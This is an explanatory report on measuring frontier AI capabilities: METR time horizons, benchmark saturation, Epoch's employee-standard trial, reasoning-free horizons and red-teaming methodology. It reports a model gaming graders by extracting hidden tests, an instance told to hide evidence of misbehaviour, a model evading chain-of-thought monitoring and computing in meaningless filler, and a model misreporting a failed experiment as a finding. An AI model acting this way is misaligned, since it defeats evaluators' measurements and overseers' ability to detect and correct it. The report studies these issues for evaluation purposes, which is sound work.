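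METR then chooses a scaffold for the model on a small set of practice tasks and runs the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time. The last step is to fit a curve to all the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(a − b · log₂ t)

Here t is the human time for the task in minutes, and σ is the S-shaped curve from test theory. A larger a raises the chance of success at every length, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the model succeeds half the time when a = b · log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is

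t = 2^(a/b)

Suppose a = 10 and b = 1. The 50% horizon is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. The 80% horizon is the value of t for which σ(10 − log₂ t) = 0.8. This requires 10 − log₂ t = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386, so log₂ t ≈ 8.614 and t ≈ 392 minutes, or about 6.5 hours.

The ratio between the two horizons is 2^(1.386/b), so it depends only on b, the steepness of the curve. Real curves are flatter than this example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that reproduces figures from METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.4. On a curve this flat, a modest change in success rates changes the horizon a lot.

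The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If METR's curve were right and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Extra runs of a task therefore add little information, and a tester with money for more runs would learn more from new tasks.

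Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, also questioned the shape of the curve. On METR's tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for a model than those that take 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

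The human times are uncertain as well. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of tasks it uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid measurement. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. On this evidence, the horizon is better for comparing models over time than for estimating how long a task a model can handle.

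### Claude Mythos Preview and the longest tasks

The curve can only locate a model's 50% point if the suite includes tasks that the model usually fails. According to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, this became a problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

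METR had expected this. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, this cut the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and used estimated times for the rest. By February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the strongest models were close to scoring too high for the suite to distinguish between them.

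In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its results. The estimate was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. METR's data file contains a more exact figure of about 17.4 hours, but METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The estimate supports the claim that Mythos Preview was stronger than most earlier models, but gives almost no basis for saying by how much.

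Longer tasks would raise this limit, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days on METR's current data. If that rate holds, a suite that reliably measures up to 32 hours would stay useful for only about four months longer than one that measures up to 16.

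### Three results for one model

OpenAI gave METR API access to Sol's final checkpoint (the saved version) and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks from the AI agents that developers use internally. METR had more access than ordinary customers get, but it did not receive the model's parameters.

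METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold.

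METR looks for cheating by searching the runs with language models and keywords and by checking some runs by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but for Sol it also calculated the results under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
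| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different estimates. Suppose that a model attempts a 16-hour task six times, succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR discards those runs and 67% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as success instead of failure therefore raises the odds of success tenfold, from 1:5 to 2:1. If the odds rose tenfold on every task and b were 0.5, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(ln 10/0.5), or about 24. METR's highest estimate for Sol is also about 24 times its lowest. The match is partly luck, because real cheating is not spread evenly over tasks, but a moderate amount of cheating can clearly produce a gap this large when the curve is flat.

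Counting cheating as failure may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that the reviewers missed would make the estimate too high. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Finding a hole in a grading program takes skill, but a different skill from the one the task is meant to test. The resulting estimate of 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task suite.

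Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining attempts may also be a biased sample. If a model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't solve honestly, discarding those attempts removes mostly ones that would have failed and makes the model look better than it is. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

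Cheating had affected earlier results too, though much less. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news report on METR's preliminary results for an earlier OpenAI model, gives a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours, about 2.3 times as long, if exploits count. According to Metavert's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR had also rewritten or dropped some easily exploited tasks when it updated the suite in January.

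More careful review will catch some of the cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that the model's chain of thought explicitly justified the cheating in 72% of episodes. Access to the chain of thought therefore helps testers, but a reviewer who relied on it alone would miss more than a quarter of the cases.

METR also believes that the amount of cheating depends on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Another team using different instructions might therefore see less cheating and measure a different time horizon for the same model. This would be more informative than more runs of the original setup, since it could show which tasks Sol can solve without cheating.

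### Judging Sol without a horizon

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous, so it relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

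Public evidence supports the same conclusion. On its launch page, OpenAI reported that Sol came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several kinds of tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, with a doubling every 129 days, gives about 25 hours by late June, which is inside both of METR's intervals.

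This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because METR relied on scores from the company whose model it was assessing and can't use a trend to detect a model that departs from it. The evidence is probably good enough for METR's conclusion, which leaves a lot of room for error because a model would have to be far ahead of its rivals to automate AI research. It would not support a claim that Sol was, for example, twice as capable as its predecessor.

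METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and that OpenAI had detected other incidents in its own use of the model and reported them to METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as seeking power. A future model with a cleaner record could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a model hid its cheating, a low rate of detected cheating would be hard to interpret, and so would the time horizon that depended on it.

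### Confidentiality and review

METR evaluated Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could publish any part that relied only on information that is now public, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For this reason, METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

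METR worked under the same kind of agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, and published a similar note. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization takes no payment for its risk assessments. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, while the major AI companies give it free computing credits. Money is therefore a smaller concern than access to models, which a company can refuse next time.

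A later study showed that closer access does not always give the public more evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a report on 5 November 2026 about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The study covered unreleased models, which no outsider could have tested independently. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Anthropic has also said that it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access. They will be able to see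 far more than METR saw of Sol, but readers will be able to check their conclusions only against the evidence that Anthropic lets METR publish.

### New measurements since June 2026

In July METR proposed a measure that does not depend on pass-or-fail tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice for budgets below that point, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR calculated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates.

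Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that they were random noise. The scale has no fixed top, which avoids the difficulty with Mythos Preview. However, the human cost is very uncertain, and a single contest is weak evidence about other kinds of research.

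METR published new time-horizon results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

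Tasks like designing an evaluation have no hidden test suite for a model to extract, so they avoid the kind of cheating that spoiled the Sol measurement. But researchers have to spend time judging every answer, and the results depend on the judges' own standards, so these tasks are harder for another team to repeat.

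## Benchmarks and real work: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, three months after METR declined to endorse a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported near-perfect scores on two benchmarks designed to be hard for AI. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A month later Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, gave Astra some of its staff's work. Astra met 65% of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Much of the difference between the benchmark scores and this result comes from how people build benchmarks.

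### How researchers build a benchmark

Benchmark designers first choose tasks, usually as a compromise between what matters and what is easy to score. For FrontierMath, Epoch asked mathematicians to write new problems with answers that a program can check, such as a large number or an exact formula. This makes checking very easy and a lucky guess very unlikely. But the format leaves out writing proofs and choosing good questions, which are a large part of a mathematician's work.

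ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation built it from turn-based games that need no specialist knowledge and come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, explains that the player has to explore each game, infer its goal and plan a way to reach it.

Other benchmarks rely on many contributors. For BIG-bench, published in 2022, about 450 researchers from 132 institutions wrote 204 tasks, including logic puzzles and guessing a film from a row of emoji. Contributors proposed tasks in a public code repository and reviewed one another's work. The tasks varied widely as a result, but because they were public, they could end up in training data.

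Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers first tried questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong, so the exam was hard from the start. This filter also lets through questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Expert reviewers have to catch these errors, and any they miss keep every later model below 100%.

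Epoch also reviews other groups' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks Epoch recently reviewed, one passed, three were flawed and four came with too little information for a verdict.

Benchmark makers keep some tasks private so that developers can't train on them, by accident or on purpose. ARC Prize publishes 25 demonstration games and runs its official test on others. It calls the test games "semi-private" because the developer's servers still receive them during the test. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so Epoch withholds some from the company.

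In OpenAI's own cybersecurity testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to Astra having seen the older flaws in training.

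ARC Prize scores models against a human baseline. It paid about 500 members of the public to play its games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model scores well if it needs few actions compared with this median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore far above what a typical person achieves, although people can solve every game.

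Benchmark makers must also decide which scaffold each model runs in. Giving all models the same simple scaffold makes the comparison fair but may suit some models badly. Letting each developer supply its own gets better performance from each model but makes the scores harder to compare.

### FrontierMath and saturation

The FrontierMath scores on the launch page are consistent with a test of 41 problems. Astra probably solved 40 of them (97.6%), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 36 (87.8%), and Claude Opus 5 solved 30 (73.2%). If the 41 problems are a random sample of problems of this kind, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99.9%.

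Some of the other models' scores also changed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* magazine compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. The FrontierMath score of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, or from 36 of 41 problems to 32 and then 34. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 therefore ranged from four to eight problems, depending on the version of the page.

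Once several models solve 40 or 41 problems, the benchmark is saturated, and the remaining differences between their scores come mostly from luck and mistakes in the official answers. Researchers can still use it to check whether a cheaper or smaller model has caught up, but not to measure how far the best model's abilities exceed what it tests.

Benchmark makers can respond by adding harder tasks. Epoch's SpireClimb uses the card game *Slay the Spire*, which has adjustable difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of its games at the basic level but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Epoch's staff also had models play the sequel, which came out in 2026, to check whether high scores came only from what the models had read about the original, which is nearly ten years old.

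Another response is to use tasks that nobody has solved. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch AI's interview with two of its benchmark developers, gives the example of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved research questions. It has no ceiling in the usual sense, but researchers learn little when a model fails, since no human has succeeded either.

### The adapter dispute

OpenAI's page listed Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to Sol's 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold with two settings changed. Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which did not have those settings.

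OpenAI had described both settings in July, when Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and some short notes. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of dropping it, a technique called compaction. With both changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that these settings match how its models run in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex.

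ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games both ways and published the results on launch day. It calls a scaffold a harness, and it calls the version with retained reasoning and compaction the Provider Adapter. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score | Standard harness, cost | Provider Adapter, score | Provider Adapter, cost |
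|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Runs with the adapter were also cheaper at every setting. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

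TNW objected that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol used results from two different tests, and admitted making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Nobody has published an adapter score for Sol on the semi-private games, but if the adapter helped it there by the same factor as on the public ones, it would score about 22%. Astra is far ahead on either basis, so the objection matters less for the ranking than for the claim that Astra alone had reached the top of the benchmark.

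Evidence from an older model is more damaging to that claim. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of about 30%, completed every level in the company's own scaffold. Strands Agents ran the test itself and has a commercial interest in its scaffold doing well, so the result needs independent replication. If it also holds on the semi-private games, the official score understated by almost 70 points what a model already available to customers could do with a better scaffold.

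ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. In its view, the standard harness shows how models compare when each has to decide what to write down and remember, and the adapter shows how well a model does with memory tools built by its developer. It also holds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can and just as efficiently, should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. In its report, ARC Prize praised Astra as a "step-function change" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

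ARC Prize had expected that a model might eventually solve the games but would need many more actions than a person. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of each game in a compressed notation of its own. In a third scaffold, which let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including a maze solver and a module that predicted where guards would move. ARC Prize treats the results from this scaffold separately because the human players had no such tools.

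### Early-access testers

Some companies and writers used Astra before its release. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put more than 20 billion tokens through it in about a month. That would cost $200,000 at the standard input price of $10 per million tokens, although repeated input costs less and output costs more. The newsletter's writers built a dozen tools for their own use, replaced four paid software subscriptions and trained a program to play a strategy board game. Often one Astra agent directed 20 to 50 others, starting and stopping experiments as results came in. The writers concluded that Astra could do the job of an AI engineer.

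Such reports are valuable mainly because they cover work that no benchmark on the launch page does. But the writers chose the projects, did not publish a list of what failed, and said they wrote about Astra because OpenAI had been the most generous with trial limits. The praise from business customers on OpenAI's page is even more biased, since OpenAI chose what to print.

Comparisons between models are more useful, even when informal. The launch-day review *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* praised Astra's writing, its designs and its use of ordinary software, but found that Fable 5.1 did better on complicated apps. Astra also tended to add unnecessary text and buttons, which a test that checks only whether an app works would probably miss.

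### Epoch's employee standard

Epoch AI tried to turn this kind of hands-on judgement into a score. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho first gave AI agents three tasks from his job, and they failed all three (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger trial.

Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's staff scored the work against a rubric listing the points on which they would judge a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

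GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easy items on the list and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it. The models did best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to judge what was important.

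One of Astra's mistakes came in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The AI Security Institute warns human testers about this kind of mistake.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (a later model than September's Astra). None met the employee standard on any task, though two of Anthropic's models reached contractor level on data-centre analysis. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

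That last result is a reason to use human graders. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a similar problem with the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI work on 240 real freelance projects with a professional's work. When an AI judge did the scoring instead, one model's success rate came out almost three times too high.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. In October it removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that work. Removing tasks that models can already do leaves only those they can't yet do reliably. This keeps the test from saturating, but its average score can stay the same for months while the list of automated tasks grows.

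### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Models can reach the same total with different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported that September's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

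A simple model shows how this can produce a large gap at work. Let dᵢ be Astra's lead over Fable in skill i, and let wᵢ be the weight of that skill in a test, with the weights adding up to 1. Astra's lead on the whole test is then

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Astra is 10 points ahead of another model at well-defined problems and 30 points behind at judging what a client wants. An index that gives the first skill a weight of 0.75 shows a tie (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0). For a job that gives it a weight of 0.325, Astra is 17 points behind (0.325 × 10 − 0.675 × 30 = −17). Benchmarks favour skills that a program can score, so a model's weakness in judgement can be nearly invisible in an index.

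Users' reports on GPT-6.2 Astra fit this account. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, part of the 17 points reflects propensity rather than capability, and a user who spells out exactly what they need might get much closer to Fable's results. Epoch's trial measured what a model does when someone treats it like a new colleague, without trying to elicit its best work.

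The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks higher. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and law, but found it bad at software engineering. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a different model had replaced Fable.

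Chance may also account for some of the gap. The October trial had 11 tasks. If Astra's deficit varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The 17-point gap is a little more than twice that, so it is probably real, but its true size could easily be 5 points or 30. The tasks also all come from one small research organisation with its own house style, and a hospital or a bank might rank the two models differently.

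### Working without written reasoning

Astra's launch also led two teams to measure how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning. This matters because developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, as METR did with Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly told the model to evade monitoring, and attributed this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

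Outside researchers ran Astra on 37 existing benchmarks with its reasoning switched off and estimated a 50% time horizon with the same kind of curve that METR uses. Saturation limited the estimate because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks to show where its ability ended. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the estimated horizon was 2.5 hours, and the confidence interval had no upper limit within the range of the suite.

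The group then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate was around 40 minutes with three imaginary benchmarks and over an hour with one. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks gave 9 minutes. The group's best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, a model from earlier in the year. One critic replied that nothing in the data justified assuming a success rate of zero on longer tasks, and that Astra might well solve half of those that take people two to four hours.

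Britain's AI Security Institute made its own estimate and got 30 minutes. A separate estimate is more useful than a rerun of the same test, because the outside group's figure depended heavily on an assumption the group couldn't check. If the institute had longer tasks, or dealt with the saturated ones in another way, its result is evidence that the assumption was about right and makes both the 9-minute and the 2.5-hour figures less likely.

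The agreement is worth less if the two teams' errors are related. When two estimates each have a standard error s, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the standard error of their average is

s · √((1 + ρ)/2)

The second estimate cuts the standard error by 29% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 5% if ρ = 0.8. Two teams that take human times from the same sources, fit the same curve and run out of long tasks at the same point will tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement will make them more confident but not more accurate.

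A single time horizon can also hide how uneven the ability is. The outside group's estimates for individual benchmarks ran from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to more than two hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions. The 30-minute average doesn't show where planning falls in that range, which anyone worried about a model that plans in secret would want to know.

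The choice of prompt could also lead both teams to the same error. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that letting a model print a row of dots before its answer did not improve its arithmetic. But when the outside group added the numbers from 1 to 500 to Astra's prompt as meaningless filler, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. Astra apparently uses the extra text to do more computation, although the text contains no reasoning for a monitor to read. If neither team added such filler, their estimates of the horizon could agree closely and both be too short.

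## Red-teaming GPT-5.5 before release

Red-teaming is open-ended probing by people or programs that look for dangerous abilities, failures and ways to misuse a model. Red-teamers read each answer before choosing what to try next, so they can follow a hint to a problem that nobody had listed. Benchmarks and Epoch AI's work trial start with a list of tasks, so they can find only what someone thought to include. But red-teaming results are hard to repeat or compare, because two testers who start with the same question will soon ask different ones.

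By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for groups that played the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it for people who imitate attackers. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that AI developers applied the term "red-teaming" to very different activities. A 2023 US executive order defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, but did not specify who should take part, which flaws to look for or how to report them.

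Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Britain's AISI tested how well the model could hack. It also tested whether a determined user could get past the safeguards that keep the public from using that ability.

### How organisers set up a campaign

The 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues describes three kinds of red team. Hand-picked experts usually get the most time, and developers sometimes let them use versions of the model without safety guardrails. Crowds, hired online or gathered at an event, work under time limits and use the model through an ordinary interface. Some developers use language models to attack other models.

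The choice of red team affects what the team finds. In one exercise, testers with little time kept returning to the same risk area because they could easily get harmful answers there. Areas that take longer to attack may have gone untested, however many people took part.

Organisers also decide how long the campaign lasts, what access testers get, how to grade the findings and what to tell testers to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that all four varied widely. Campaigns ran from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some testers had a chat window, while others could attack working agents. Graders recorded anything from a yes or no to a numerical score that guided the next attack. One set of instructions told testers to "make the AI behave badly", and others named a single risk and divided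 it into subcategories.

Testers given narrow instructions study a known threat in depth but will probably miss everything else. Broad instructions leave room for surprises, but they also let testers drift towards easy targets. To measure the effect, the 2026 study took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite them for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. The same model then turned each of the 45 versions into 100 attacks and refined them based on the target's answers. The researchers used the attacks on five models with public parameters, and an AI judge graded the 20,812 usable answers.

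| Area of harm | Attacks that succeeded when instructions named only the area | When they named a subarea | When they named one specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (people's control over their own lives) | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate in two areas of harm but not in the third. Against GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, naming a severe physical harm cut success from 13.9% to about 5%, apparently because the explicit request set off refusals. In the study's statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm given in the instructions would move a 17% success rate to about 20%, and a typical change of target model would move it to about 21%. A red team that reports few problems may therefore have tested a safe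 model or used unproductive instructions.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). These features were already in the original texts, so something else about those texts may explain the differences. The attackers were programs, and people may respond to instructions differently.

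A success rate is an imperfect measure of coverage, because a hundred successful attacks that exploit one weakness raise the rate as much as a hundred that exploit different ones. The experiment shows that instructions change how often attacks work, but it can't show whether steered or free testers find more kinds of problem.

### GPT-5.5's hacking ability

AISI received two checkpoints, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. One represented the launch version, and the other refused fewer cyber requests, so testers could see more of what it could do.

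AISI mostly used fixed tasks for this part of the work. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The percentages and margins of error fit a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. GPT-5.5's average success rate on a single attempt was 66.7%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 99.6% of them in five attempts at that rate, so a few tasks were probably much harder for it than the rest.

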